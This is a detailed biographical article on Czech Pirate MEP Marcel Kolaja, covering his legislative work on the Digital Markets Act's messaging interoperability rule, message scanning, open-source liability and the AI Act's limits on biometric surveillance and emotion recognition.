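# Marcel Kolaja: Czech Pirate Party MEP and digital-rights legislator

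## Software work, the Pirate Party and the 2019 election

Marcel Kolaja is a Czech software specialist who sat in the European Parliament for the Czech Pirate Party from July 2019 to July 2024. He held office in the Parliament throughout his term, first as a Vice-President and then as a Quaestor, one of five members who oversee administrative and financial matters that affect their colleagues. Since 2025 he has directed European policy at Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation. During his term, the European Union wrote much of its present law on online platforms, digital markets and artificial intelligence. His Access Now staff profile, *Marcel Kolaja*, lists the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act among the laws he worked on directly.

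The main reason to look closely at Kolaja's record is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk. He wrote one committee's opinion on it, then opposed the final text because of its rules on biometric surveillance. Distrust of surveillance was part of his party's programme long before the Act was drafted, and he became interested in EU law in his early twenties through a fight over software patents.

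### Software and city politics in Brno

Kolaja studied at the Faculty of Informatics of Masaryk University in Brno and holds a bachelor's degree, according to *Z Brna do Evropy. Cesta vyšla dvěma Pirátům* (Lankašová, 2019), a newspaper profile published in the days after his election. He stayed in Brno to work.

Kolaja's signed *Declaration of Members' Financial Interests*, dated December 2022, lists his employer before Parliament as Red Hat Czech and his jobs there as programme manager and product manager. Red Hat is an American company whose business is based on open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. In 2017, about 1,000 of Red Hat's roughly 10,000 employees worked in Brno. Just before the election, Kolaja was managing an enterprise version of Linux, the open-source operating system, according to *We need to bring the European politics back home*, a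 mid-2019 interview in Czech Leaders. He was campaigning against software patents before he took the job, since Red Hat Czech dates only from 2007.

The declaration also lists his seats on the city of Brno's IT commission and on the supervisory board of SAKO Brno, the municipal waste company. He supplied IT services to two other firms. He was also a board member and chair of Otevřená města (Open Cities), an association he helped found that helps town halls be more transparent. Kolaja repeated the same list in his *Declaration of Members' Private Interests* in February 2024. Both forms cover only the three years before a member takes office, so they don't show when he joined Red Hat.

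In May 2019, Kolaja was next in line for a Pirate seat on Brno's city council. *Chceme izolovat ANO v europarlamentu* (Nguyen, 2019) noted shortly before the European election that a seat in the European Parliament would be his first political office.

### The software patent campaign

A patent gives its holder the exclusive right to use an invention for a limited time, even against people who arrive at the same idea independently. Copyright protects only the code a programmer wrote, so others are free to write different code that does the same thing. The European Patent Convention of 1973 excludes computer programs "as such" from patents, but patent offices still granted patents on inventions that run in software. In 2002 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a directive to make national practice consistent.

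*Patents directive killed by European Parliament*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that the Commission's text required an invention carried out by software to make a contribution to a technical field that was not obvious to a person of normal skill in that field. The directive's reach depended on how much the word "technical" would exclude. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigned on the issue, thought it would exclude almost nothing. Its chronology of the dispute, *Software Patents in Europe*, charges that the proposal opened software, calculation rules and business processes to unlimited patenting while stating that it did not.

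Free-software developers had particular reason to worry about software patents. A single program combines many methods, any of which might be covered by somebody's patent. A large company can pay for searches, licences and lawsuits, or trade its own patents for access to a rival's. A volunteer project has no patents to trade, and it cannot easily pay a royalty per copy when anyone is free to make copies. eWeek's *EU Rejects Controversial Software Patents Proposal* lists Microsoft, IBM, Nokia, SAP and Siemens among the directive's supporters. Big software firms argued that patents would encourage research spending and protect European inventions against American competition.

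The European Parliament first voted on the proposal in September 2003 and rewrote much of it. *Patent law*, Parliament's official summary of the vote, gives the count as 361 to 157, with 28 abstentions. The amended text treated algorithms as inherently non-technical. It required a patentable invention to teach something new about "the use of controllable forces of nature", which would have excluded pure data processing. It also let programmers use a patented technique where two systems needed it to exchange data.

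The Council, where national governments sit, removed most of those limits in May 2004. Poland blocked formal adoption that December by having the item taken off the agenda of an agriculture and fisheries meeting. In February 2005 between 250 and 300 people demonstrated in Brussels, many of them in striped prison clothes, and handed out bananas (EDRi, *Brussels demonstration against software patents*, 2005). The Council still adopted its version in March. On 6 July 2005 Parliament ended the directive by rejecting it by 648 votes to 14, with 18 abstentions.

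That margin overstates how far members agreed about software patents. Michel Rocard, the former French prime minister steering the proposal, told members before the vote that Parliament was split fifty-fifty. According to the European Parliament's *Patent law* (2005), all the political groups chose rejection over the risk of a result they could not accept. The campaigners had stopped the Council's text, but they had not won the limits of 2003, and patent offices carried on under the old convention.

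Kolaja's role in this is hard to determine. He told Czech Leaders that he began to follow European politics in 2003, before Czechia joined the EU, and decided "to contribute as an activist" because he believed patents would obstruct open-source software, smaller companies and innovation in general. Lankašová also reports that he spoke out against them. Neither account describes a particular action he took or a leading role, so it is safest to regard him as one participant among many.

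### What the Pirates stood for

Pirate parties began in Sweden, where the first demand, in 2006, was to legalise online file sharing. A trial over file sharing brought the Swedish party publicity and 7.1 per cent of the vote in the 2009 European election. Pink and Folvarčný recount in *The Czech Pirate Party* how a Czech programmer, Jiří Kadeřávek, took up the idea, participants in an online forum worked out the name and statutes, and the Interior Ministry registered the Czech Pirate Party on 17 June 2009.

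The party's early programme was short, calling for a review of intellectual property rights and for free speech, access to information and more direct democracy. Pink and Folvarčný add that the party regards any surveillance of internet users or mobile communications as unacceptable. The party offered voters little on foreign policy or the economy until it published a full manifesto for the 2017 parliamentary election. *Is there a Pirate Nation, and how populist is it?* (Svatoňová, Custodi and Slačálek, 2026) traces the party's origins to the free software movement and to protest against copyright enforcement online. It describes the party's outlook, after several right-libertarians had left, as social liberalism with left-libertarian leanings and "a strong mistrust of state power". The party was an obvious fit for Kolaja, who had campaigned against software patents.

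The Pirate Party won 0.80 per cent of the vote in the 2010 parliamentary election and 2.66 per cent in 2013, then 10.79 per cent and 22 seats in 2017. By then its focus had shifted from copyright to transparency, digital public services and opposition to Andrej Babiš, the billionaire founder of the ANO movement, who became prime minister that year.

Kolaja joined the Czech Pirate Party in 2010. From March to November 2011 he was co-chair of Pirate Parties International, the movement's umbrella body. His term began at an assembly in Friedrichshafen, Germany, where parties from Slovenia, Canada, Morocco and New Zealand were among those applying to join, according to Pirate Parties International's *Voting forms* (2011). In 2014 he was second on the Czech list for the European Parliament, behind the party's chairman Ivan Bartoš. The Pirates won 4.78 per cent of the vote, missing the five per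 cent threshold.

He later told Kalenská (2019), in *EU ohrožují lobbisti i oligarchové. Babiš je jako prodejce hrnců*, that the result was a success and that the campaign had won the party media attention, which helped it enter the national parliament. The order of the results is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it. In January 2019 the party chose him as its lead candidate for the next European election, although he had held no prominent post in it.

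### The 2019 programme

Kolaja campaigned on farming and food as well as the internet. In the interview with Kalenská he talked at length about drought, which he blamed on climate change and bad farming. He wanted to make every farm subsidy conditional on care for the soil, including crop rotation and a limit on field size, and to cap payments to the largest agricultural companies. When Kalenská asked how much he would cut rapeseed growing, he admitted that the party had no figure. He also promised to reopen the rules on food that manufacturers sell in the same packaging under the same name but with different contents in different countries.

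Kolaja supported the euro but opposed Czech entry for the time being. He did not want the Czech Republic, which was poorer and less indebted, to rescue Italy, whose debts were about 132 per cent of its annual output. Asked for the three greatest threats to the Union, he named corporate lobbying, oligarchs and nationalists, and he counted Babiš among them.

In the interview with Nguyen, Kolaja said he wanted an EU-level tax on large digital companies because a multinational could dodge a national one, for instance by selling its advertising through an intermediary. If the EU would not act, he would accept a Czech tax to put pressure on other governments. He also wanted far more openness about lobbying than the existing register provided.

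The Pirates had fought the new copyright directive as internet censorship. Kolaja expected companies to build their systems to satisfy the harshest version that any large member state adopted, because running separate systems for each country would not be worth the cost. He therefore argued that the Czech parliament should write its own version early and set the standard. He was shrewd about companies but optimistic about Czech influence, since by his own reasoning a strict law in France or Germany would still determine how companies built their systems.

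Kolaja promised to work on consumer protection, civil liberties and the single market, including its digital side. The AI legislation later emerged from those fields, but artificial intelligence did not come up in any of these interviews.

### The result and the choice of group

The Pirates had aimed for 20 per cent of the vote and five seats. They came third with 13.95 per cent and three of the 21 Czech seats, on a turnout of 28.72 per cent, according to the Czech Statistical Office's announcement of the result, *Česko zná jména nových europoslanců* (2019). ANO won with 21.18 per cent and six seats. Kolaja preferred to compare the outcome with 2014, when the party's share was about a third as large.

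Czech voters can mark preferred candidates on a party's list, and a candidate moves to the top if at least five per cent of the party's voters mark them. Kolaja received 15,398 of these votes, more than any other Pirate, but his 4.65 per cent was just below the threshold. Český statistický úřad's *Výsledky přednostního hlasování pro jednotlivé kandidáty* shows that nobody on the list reached it, so the party's own order decided who was elected: Kolaja, Markéta Gregorová and Mikuláš Peksa. Lukáš Blažej, fourth on the list, received more personal votes than Peksa but did not win a seat.

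Members of the European Parliament sit in political groups, which divide committee places and responsibility for legislation among themselves, so a party with three seats has little influence outside one. During the campaign, Kolaja had described the Pirates as a party of the liberal centre and told Nguyen that they might join the liberals, the Greens or a new group. He hoped that they could push ANO out of the liberal camp.

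That hope failed because the liberal group, renamed Renew Europe, kept ANO, and the Pirates refused to sit with a party whose leader faced criminal prosecution and a conflict of interest. Kolaja also told Czech Leaders that Greens/EFA, the group of Greens and regionalist parties, had offered good terms, especially on committee places. He said the Pirates' joining had made it larger than the nationalist group, which strengthened both Greens/EFA and the Pirates in Parliament. The Pirates were also closer to the Greens on policy than the word "liberal" suggests. *Die tschechische Piratenpartei*, a later study of the party's environmental policy, describes positions that resemble those of pragmatic European Greens. Still, by Kolaja's account, bargaining and the quarrel with Babiš weighed heavily in the choice.

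Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party joined the same group, giving the Pirates four MEPs. They had one in the previous Parliament, Julia Reda of Germany. Kolaja led the delegation.

### How an EU law is made

As a rule, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The proposal may be a directive, which each country must turn into national law, or a regulation, such as the AI Act, which applies directly. Parliament sends the proposal to the committee that covers the subject. The committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur to draft Parliament's amendments and gather a majority for them. Every other political group can name a shadow rapporteur to negotiate with the rapporteur on its behalf, which lets members of small groups influence the wording of a law.

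Other committees with an interest in the subject may adopt an opinion, which is a set of amendments they recommend to the committee responsible. Each opinion has its own rapporteur and its own vote, but the committee responsible can generally reject the amendments. That committee then votes on its report, and the full Parliament, called the plenary, decides Parliament's position.

Parliament and the Council have to agree on the same text. Parliament amended the software patent proposal, the Council responded with its own version, and the file returned to Parliament for a second reading. *Patent law* (2005), the European Parliament's record of the committee stage, shows that the committee passed Rocard's report by 16 votes to 10. The report broadly accepted the Council's text, with amendments. In plenary, however, an amendment at second reading needs a majority of all members, including those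 who are absent. The chamber was evenly divided, so neither camp could count on that majority, which helps to explain why both settled for rejection.

Parliament and the Council now avoid such a standoff on most laws through trilogues, closed meetings in which their negotiators bargain with the Commission's help. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, and the shadow rapporteurs take part. The negotiators usually work from a table that sets the three institutions' versions side by side, and they trade concessions across the whole law until they reach a provisional deal. Parliament and the Council must then approve it. Members can still propose amendments, but adopting one would reopen the negotiations, so in practice an MEP who objects to one chapter has to decide whether to vote against the entire law.

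## His offices and digital legislation in the European Parliament

Both of Kolaja's offices gave him a seat in the Bureau, the body that runs Parliament. He became a Vice-President in July 2019, just after he arrived, and served until January 2022. He was then a Quaestor until July 2024. He did most of his legislative work in the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), where he negotiated the Digital Markets Act for Greens/EFA. He helped secure a rule that requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with competing apps.

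### Vice-President and Quaestor

The Bureau consists of the President, 14 Vice-Presidents and five Quaestors. It drafts Parliament's own budget and decides on staff, administration and organisation. Vice-Presidents can stand in for the President, for instance by chairing debates. Quaestors have only an advisory role in the Bureau, and the President gives each of them particular duties. The European Parliament lists office equipment, notices on the premises, permission to film and the library service among the duties of one of Kolaja's fellow Quaestors.

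Both offices last two and a half years. A candidate needs the backing of a political group or of one-twentieth of all members. In each of the first two ballots, candidates need an absolute majority of the votes cast to win, but in a third ballot those with the most votes are elected. The groups try to divide the posts roughly in proportion to their size, which helps to explain how a newcomer from a party with three seats could become a Vice-President.

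Kolaja stood for Vice-President again in January 2022 and lost. He received 247 votes in the first ballot and 239 in the second, about 100 short of a majority each time, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament's new Vice-Presidents and Quaestors*. He withdrew, and his Greens/EFA colleague Heidi Hautala took the last seat. The next day he ran for Quaestor. Karol Karski, a Polish conservative who had held that office since 2014, led him 321 votes to 277 in the first round, but Kolaja beat him 344 to 324 in the second.

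### Open-source software in the institutions

As Vice-President, Kolaja promoted open-source software, the field he had worked in before his election. He welcomed Parliament's decision to recommend it to the EU institutions. He said this would help to end dependence on single suppliers and promised that the Pirates would expose attempts to get round the recommendation, according to the It's FOSS article *EU Parliament Strongly Recommends Developing and Using Open Source Software*. He called the decision a "strong recommendation", so officials could still buy other software.

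He raised the subject again as a Quaestor, when Parliament examined its own accounts for 2022. Parltrack's *3 Amendments of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2023/2130(DEC)* includes a new paragraph in which he argued that open-source software lets Parliament find and fix weaknesses itself and keep its data on its own servers. Another amendment appears to remove the word "satisfaction" from a passage praising the remote vote of January 2022, in which he was elected Quaestor.

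His most tangible result was FOSSEPS (Free and Open Source Solutions for European Public Services), a pilot project, which is a type of budget item that lets Parliament have the Commission test an idea for up to two years. The European Commission credits Kolaja with commissioning it through Parliament. The project began in February 2022 (European Commission, *European Parliament and Commission launch the Free an Open Source Software*, 2022). It was meant to get public administrations to pool money, security audits and software that each would otherwise pay for alone. The Commission's charter (2022) also called for urgent work to identify the open-source programs that public services depend on.

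By 2024 the project had a study of critical software and a software catalogue compiled from national ones. Slides from FOSDEM (2024), an annual open-source conference in Brussels, define a program as critical if an organisation needs it for key services and its upkeep is at risk. The study scored the needs of five software projects, including the office suite LibreOffice and the data transfer tool curl. Funding and additional contributors each scored 15 points, compared with 8 for security audits. The project could identify these needs, but its two-year pilot funding could not pay for long-term maintenance.

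### Committee seats and activity counts

Kolaja was a full member of only one committee, IMCO. He was a substitute in the Committee on Culture and Education (CULT), the special committee on artificial intelligence (AIDA) and the inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware (PEGA). A substitute can speak, table amendments and draft reports, but votes only when a full member from the same group is absent. His Greens/EFA profile lists him as a full member of IMCO and a substitute in CULT and AIDA. It also lists him as a full member of the delegation for relations with the United States and a substitute in the one for India. On his website, Kolaja wrote that he "engages in" the three committees, without distinguishing full from substitute membership.

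Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's records, credits him with 1,745 amendments, 22 shadow opinions, 6 shadow reports and 2 opinions of his own. The earliest shadow opinions it lists, all from July 2020, concern liability for AI and the future Digital Services Act.

Amendment counts are a poor measure of influence, mainly because every member who signs an amendment gets credit for it. Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2020/0374(COD)* lists 196 amendments to the Digital Markets Act, about one in nine of his total. Many of the same texts appear in Parltrack's *141 Amendments of Kim VAN SPARRENTAK related to 2020/0374(COD)*, which covers his Dutch colleague in the Greens/EFA group. One amendment in the European Parliament's *Änderungsanträge 303* (2021) bears both their names and that of Rasmus Andresen, a German Green, "on behalf of" the whole group. Kolaja also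 proposed almost the same change to the law's tenth recital twice, evidently in two committees, and the total includes both. It also gives amendments rejected in committee the same weight as those that became law.

Three of Kolaja's six shadow reports, on digital education and on uses of AI, were resolutions with no legal force. The other three concerned legislation: motor insurance, the Digital Markets Act and liability for defective products. Parltrack's *6 Shadow reports of Marcel KOLAJA* dates the motor insurance report to January 2019, six months before he took his seat, so he must have joined that file later.

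### What Kolaja wanted from the Digital Markets Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large technology companies that other businesses and the public can hardly avoid, and sets out in advance what they must and must not do. Competition law, by contrast, mostly works case by case, after a company has misbehaved.

Kolaja wanted the Act to address one reason people stay with a service they dislike. Anyone who leaves WhatsApp loses touch with the friends, relatives and colleagues who stay. Persuading them to move is hard, because each of them has other contacts to persuade. In an interview with Competition Wave (2026), a blog on competition policy, he said such a market "can hardly be described as contestable", meaning that a better rival has little chance of winning customers.

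His remedy was horizontal interoperability, which lets people on competing services communicate, as Gmail users do with users of other email providers. The Commission had proposed only vertical interoperability, which gives other companies' services access to features of a gatekeeper's operating system. In 2021 Kolaja tabled amendments to require gatekeepers to open their messaging services and social networks.

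He also wanted the Act to cover web browsers, voice assistants and connected televisions. He proposed giving gatekeepers three months to comply instead of six. He also proposed that a company qualify as a gatekeeper with either 45 million monthly users or 10,000 business customers in the EU, whereas the Commission required both.

### From Parliament's position to the final law

Parliament adopted its position in December 2021 by 642 votes to 8, with 46 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Markets Act*. It added browsers, virtual assistants and connected televisions to the services covered, but a company still had to meet both user thresholds to count as a gatekeeper. It also raised the financial thresholds, for example from €6.5 billion to €8 billion in annual European turnover. In EUbusiness' *DMA* (2021), the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) welcomed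 the new interoperability duties but regretted that fewer companies would count as gatekeepers.

Parliament's text contained both duties Kolaja had sought. A gatekeeper would have to connect its messaging service to any competitor's on request, free of charge and "under objectively the same conditions and quality" as it had itself. A parallel clause covered social networks and left the Commission to specify how it would work. Kolaja called this great news for consumers but said he would have liked clearer wording. That reservation appears in his press release, which EU Reporter printed as *Protection of users is at the heart of the Digital Markets Act*, but not in his statement in Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to vote on milestone regulation of digital giants* (2021).

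In the trilogue, European Commission officials gave the negotiators a list of objections titled *Non-paper from the Commission services on interoperability for messenger services*. The most serious concerned end-to-end encryption, which allows only the sender and the recipient to read a message. It works between two services only if both use the same method, and most services have their own. A gateway could translate between methods, but messages would then no longer be end-to-end encrypted in the strict sense, and attackers would gain a new point of entry. Services that collect very little information about their users might also have to share more of it with the gatekeeper.

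The officials also doubted the economics. Many people already keep several messaging apps on their phones at almost no cost. If WhatsApp users could reach everyone from within the app, they would have less reason to install a competitor, and the rule might strengthen the company it was meant to weaken. Kolaja expected the opposite, because people who could still reach their WhatsApp contacts from another app would be free to leave. Both effects are plausible, and only experience could show which was larger.

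The paper offered three options. The Commission could study the matter first, gatekeepers could tell users which of their contacts were on other services, or the law could require interoperability for messaging and postpone it for social networks. If the negotiators chose to require it, they also had to decide who would set the technical terms. A gatekeeper could open its own interface for basic functions, which would be quicker, or European standards bodies could write an open standard that everyone would use.

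The March 2022 agreement followed the third course and relied on the gatekeeper's interface. It covered messaging in a separate provision, Article 7, but left social networks for the Commission to consider later. Browsers and virtual assistants stayed in the Act, as did the six-month deadline.

Kolaja called the outcome a major success for consumers' freedom of choice in Greens/EFA's *Great success for users* (2022). When Parliament approved the final text that July, he credited "our pressure" for the messaging rule, in Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to give final green light to regulation of digital giants*. Four years later he was more modest, telling Competition Wave that many people had argued for interoperability before him and he "just happened to be in the position" to propose it. The later account seems fair. He put the idea into legal form and defended it in the negotiations,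 but it took many other people to secure a majority of 642 votes and a compromise close to one the Commission had sketched. He also attributed much of the resistance to politicians not understanding a technical subject, although the Commission's objections were specific and technical.

### How the messaging rule has worked

The Commission designated WhatsApp and Messenger, both owned by Meta, in September 2023. Article 7 introduces the duties in stages, and European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* gives the deadlines. WhatsApp's progress has been slow:

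| Function | Deadline for WhatsApp | First use with an outside app |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between two people | March 2024 | November 2025 |
| Group chats | September 2025 | December 2026 |
| Voice and video calls | September 2027 | Not yet due |

The gaps do not prove that Meta broke the law. A gatekeeper must publish its technical and commercial terms, but it only has to connect services that ask, normally within three months. The first two apps to connect were BirdyChat and Haiket, neither a major competitor. Stan (2026) reported on 4 December in *WhatsApp users in Europe can now join group chats from another app* that only BirdyChat, now renamed Balsio, supports group chats so far. WhatsApp users must also switch on messaging with other apps before anyone on those apps can reach them.

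When the first apps connected in November 2025, Kolaja wrote online that "real effects on the market are starting to appear". By April 2026 he was more critical, telling Competition Wave that both apps were still putting people on waiting lists. A competitor had to build to Meta's specification and sign agreements with Meta, whereas with an open protocol it could follow a published standard. He wanted the Commission to check whether Meta's conditions, such as confidentiality agreements, unnecessarily burdened smaller companies.

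Part of this trouble stems from the 2022 compromise. The Commission's paper had warned that small providers would bear the cost of adapting to a gatekeeper's interface, and had argued that an open standard would prevent the gatekeeper from designing the interface in its own favour. The negotiators chose the gatekeeper's interface as the quicker method, but the first connection still came 20 months after the deadline.

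Another obstacle is that some competitors do not want to connect. Kolaja had promised that people could move to "more privacy-friendly services" without losing their contacts. Signal, the best-known service of that kind, announced soon after the Act took effect that it would not ask for interoperability. A representative of Element, a company that builds on the open messaging standard Matrix, told Competition Wave that Signal regards sharing its users' data with other services as incompatible with its approach to privacy. Element, which does not track where its users are, objects to Meta's requirement that outside services establish whether their users are in the EU. Kolaja was surprised that the Commission left out Apple's iMessage, which the legislators had discussed.

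The Commission is more optimistic. Its first review of the Act, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), lists messaging among the early benefits because a small European company has entered the market. This shows that the connection can work, but not that people are leaving WhatsApp, which was the aim of Kolaja's amendment.

In the same review, the Commission judged it too early to pursue his other aim of extending the duty to social networks. An outside study had found limited demand and greater technical difficulty than with messaging, and the messaging rule was still new. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called the decision a shame. Kolaja had argued weeks earlier that social networks would be easier to connect, because most posts are public or go to a circle of contacts and need no end-to-end encryption. He pointed to Mastodon, a social network that already exchanges posts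 with others through a shared protocol. He is right about encryption, but Mastodon's developers built it to connect, while the large commercial networks differ widely in their features, and each would have to deal with illegal content arriving from the others.

### Message scanning

Kolaja and the other Pirates opposed the child sexual abuse regulation, which the Commission proposed in May 2022. It would have let authorities order a messaging service to search its users' communications for images of abuse and for adults trying to groom children. Encrypted services were not exempt, and because they cannot read their users' messages, they could have complied only by weakening the encryption or by checking messages on the phone before they were sent.

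Supporters of the proposal had a serious case. Many investigations begin when an online service reports an image that its software has recognised. If a service cannot inspect content, abuse there may stay hidden unless somebody reports it, which a child often cannot do. Software can also recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, without anyone reading private conversations.

The Pirates replied that the plan would put everyone's private messages under surveillance to find a few offenders. Software that guesses whether an unfamiliar picture or conversation is criminal makes mistakes, and across billions of messages even a low error rate would overwhelm the police with false reports. Governments could also later use the same system to search for other material. The Pirates instead wanted searches of suspects' communications on a judge's order. Their case against scanning is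 stronger for software that assesses new material than for software that matches known images, where errors are much rarer. Their reply also leaves open how the police would find offenders whom nobody yet suspects.

In November 2023, Parliament adopted a position largely in line with the Pirates' views. It protected end-to-end encrypted messages and limited scanning orders to people or groups under reasonable suspicion. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate, negotiated it for Greens/EFA, so he deserves more of the credit than Kolaja. The proposal was still unresolved when Kolaja's term ended, as national governments had been unable to agree on their position.

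### Open-source liability and media freedom

Kolaja's software background mattered more directly in two laws that Parliament approved in March 2024. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected devices and software to build in security and fix vulnerabilities after sale. The Product Liability Directive, on which he was a shadow rapporteur, treats software as a product, so its maker can owe compensation for defects. Both laws suit companies that sell finished products. But volunteer developers, as in the dispute over software patents, have no revenue to cover the costs and cannot know where their code will be used.

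Kolaja wanted to protect that kind of development, and both laws exempt open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds open-source code into its own product remains liable for defects in it. The Cyber Resilience Act also sets lighter duties for foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects intended for commercial use. Kolaja was one of many advocates for such protections, and open-source organisations had campaigned hard for them.

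He was more ambivalent about the European Media Freedom Act, a law meant to protect editors from political interference and journalists from surveillance. In November 2022 he wrote the article *Pros and Cons of the European Media Freedom Act* for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens. The final law, which Parliament also approved in March 2024, restricts but does not ban the use of spyware against journalists. Authorities may still use it to investigate serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a judge or another independent authority.

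## His work on the AI Act and biometric surveillance

Kolaja wrote two committee opinions on artificial intelligence, one in 2020 on its use by police and courts and one in 2022 on the AI Act. Both times he wanted a ban on facial recognition in public places, but the committee adopted something weaker. The final Act restricts live facial recognition by the police but lets governments permit it for certain purposes, which was Kolaja's main reason for opposing the law.

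Remote biometric identification is the legal term for identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Police can do this live, as people pass a camera, or later from recordings.

### The opinion on policing

In 2020 Kolaja drafted IMCO's opinion on a resolution on AI in criminal law that Parliament's civil liberties committee was preparing. His draft called on the Commission to ban facial recognition in public spaces and the automated sorting of travellers into risk categories at borders. Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2020/2016(INI)* shows that he then tried to add autonomous lethal weapons, mass scoring of citizens and predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast crimes, to the proposed bans.

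IMCO adopted the opinion on 3 September 2020 by 40 votes to 4, without the ban. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Stanovisko Výboru pro vnitřní trh a ochranu spotřebitelů* (2020), asks the Commission to regulate how authorities buy and use such technology and welcomes its work on possible rules, including a ban in some circumstances. Kolaja had wanted police software to be open source, and the committee agreed to this where possible. The next day, he described the compromise accurately in the European Pirates' *Robocop as a regular part of our lives?* (2020), saying only that the committee had asked the Commission to consider a ban "in some cases".

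Kolaja voted against three reports on AI in plenary in October 2020, partly because he thought they neglected mass surveillance. A few months later, Parliament debated a report that only asked the Commission to consider a moratorium on facial recognition. In a joint press release published by Patrick Breyer, Kolaja called that "simply unacceptable".

Parliament adopted the policing resolution in October 2021 by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. Members had first voted 403 to 259 to keep its most disputed passage, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic moment*. The passage urged the Commission to ban police from processing biometric data in ways that lead to mass surveillance in public places. In European Pirates' *Breakthrough* (2021), Kolaja welcomed it as a call for a ban on facial recognition in public space.

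The European Parliament's resolution, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), was narrower than that. A separate paragraph asks only for a moratorium on police facial recognition until the technology meets certain standards, with an exception for identifying victims. Members left room to argue about when a camera system amounts to mass surveillance. The resolution had no legal force, but supporters of a ban could cite the majority behind it when Parliament turned to the AI Act.

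### His objections to the Commission's proposal

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 5 of the proposal banned a few uses of AI, and Annex III listed high-risk uses, which would have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Parliament's Committee on Culture and Education (CULT) made Kolaja its opinion rapporteur that July, and he set out his objections in the article *The AI Act from the CULT perspective*.

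His first objection was that public authorities could escape the bans by invoking public security, and he accused the Hungarian government of persecuting journalists on those grounds during the pandemic. But the published proposal had no exception that broad. Its exceptions covered police use of live biometric identification to find victims, prevent attacks and trace suspects in 32 categories of crime.

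He also wanted independent bodies to check high-risk systems. The Commission's proposal would have let most companies assess their own products and declare that they complied, even for software used to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The Commission reasoned that few outside certifiers had experience with AI. That was a fair argument for phasing in external checks, though companies would still be assessing themselves in the meantime.

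Kolaja's third demand came from his open-source background. He wanted companies to be encouraged to publish their code and training data under free licences, so that academics and campaigners could audit their systems at any time. The training data matters more than he suggested, because code alone reveals little about a system that has learned its behaviour from examples. The data is also harder to publish, because it often contains personal information or other people's copyrighted work.

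### What the Culture Committee adopted

Kolaja presented his draft opinion on 15 March 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Marcel Kolaja calls for a ban on facial recognition* (2022) reports that he warned against giving a "blank cheque" to governments that want to track and persecute their own citizens. CULT adopted the opinion on 15 June by 24 votes to none.

The unanimous vote is little evidence of support for a ban, because the members were not voting on one. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022) opens with a justification in which Kolaja proposes to ban remote biometric identification in public places. None of the 71 amendments that follow would impose that ban, and none changes Article 5. One amendment, to recital 33 in the Act's preamble, keeps the Commission's statement that both live and recorded identification should count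 as high-risk.

According to the justification, there would also be a wider ban on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), and software that writes news or recommends films and programmes would be classed as high-risk. The amendments contain neither measure. Under them, services that recommend news or culture would disclose the main parameters they use. Kolaja probably wrote the justification for his draft and left it unchanged after the committee had negotiated the amendments. The amendments also omit his demands for outside checks and open code.

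Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists the bans he sought. Judging by their numbering, he proposed the bans on emotion recognition and exam surveillance in the culture committee (CULT), and the bans on remote biometric identification in the committees responsible for the Act. The list doesn't include co-signatories, so he may not have written them alone. In *Biometric mass surveillance*, Breyer credited the Greens/EFA group with proposing a biometric ban.

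Kolaja also voluntarily published a list of those who had given him input. It includes EDRi, BEUC, Huawei, the Czech exam company Scio and Access Now, which later employed him.

### His demands and the final law

| Subject | Amendments under his name | CULT opinion | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-proctoring | Ban for minors | High-risk | High-risk |
| Emotion recognition | Ban, except for health and research | High-risk in exams; clearer notice elsewhere | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |
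| AI literacy | No separate amendment | Duty on companies, other users, the EU and governments | Duty on providers and professional users |
| Live biometric identification | Ban | Commission's partial ban left unchanged | Ban on police use in public places, with exceptions |
| Recorded biometric identification | Ban | High-risk | High-risk, with extra limits on police |

His clearest success concerned e-proctoring, software that watches students during tests to detect cheating. The Commission had listed software that grades students or decides on admissions, but not software that monitors them. CULT added systems for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests", and the Act contains the same words. Kolaja told IEU Monitoring (2022) that a system trained mostly on lighter skin might, for example, report that a darker-skinned student was holding a dark object. He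 later added that a badly trained program could mistake noise in a dormitory hallway for cheating.

However, he overstated the Act's effect in European Pirates' *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act* (2024), where he said it would "put a stop" to false accusations. The software's maker must manage the risk of errors, use suitable data and allow for human oversight, but it checks its own compliance, under the procedure he had criticised. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that aimed to delay these duties.

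High-risk status also does not address part of his original case, because better software does not change the power schools have over their pupils. He cited that power in his amendment and argued that pupils can hardly refuse to be watched.

Kolaja argued in his amendment that emotion recognition relies on the false assumption that people everywhere express feelings in the same way. In European Pirates' *Historic vote* (2023), he called the idea "completely pseudo-scientific" and worried about its effect on careers and schooling. The Act bans the technology in workplaces and education, so exam software may be used to detect a hidden phone but not to infer that a student is nervous. Police and border guards can still use it under the rules for high-risk systems. If the readings are as unreliable as Kolaja argued, they could do at least as much damage in a police interview. The narrower ban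 makes more sense as a way to protect people from employers and schools, which they find hard to refuse.

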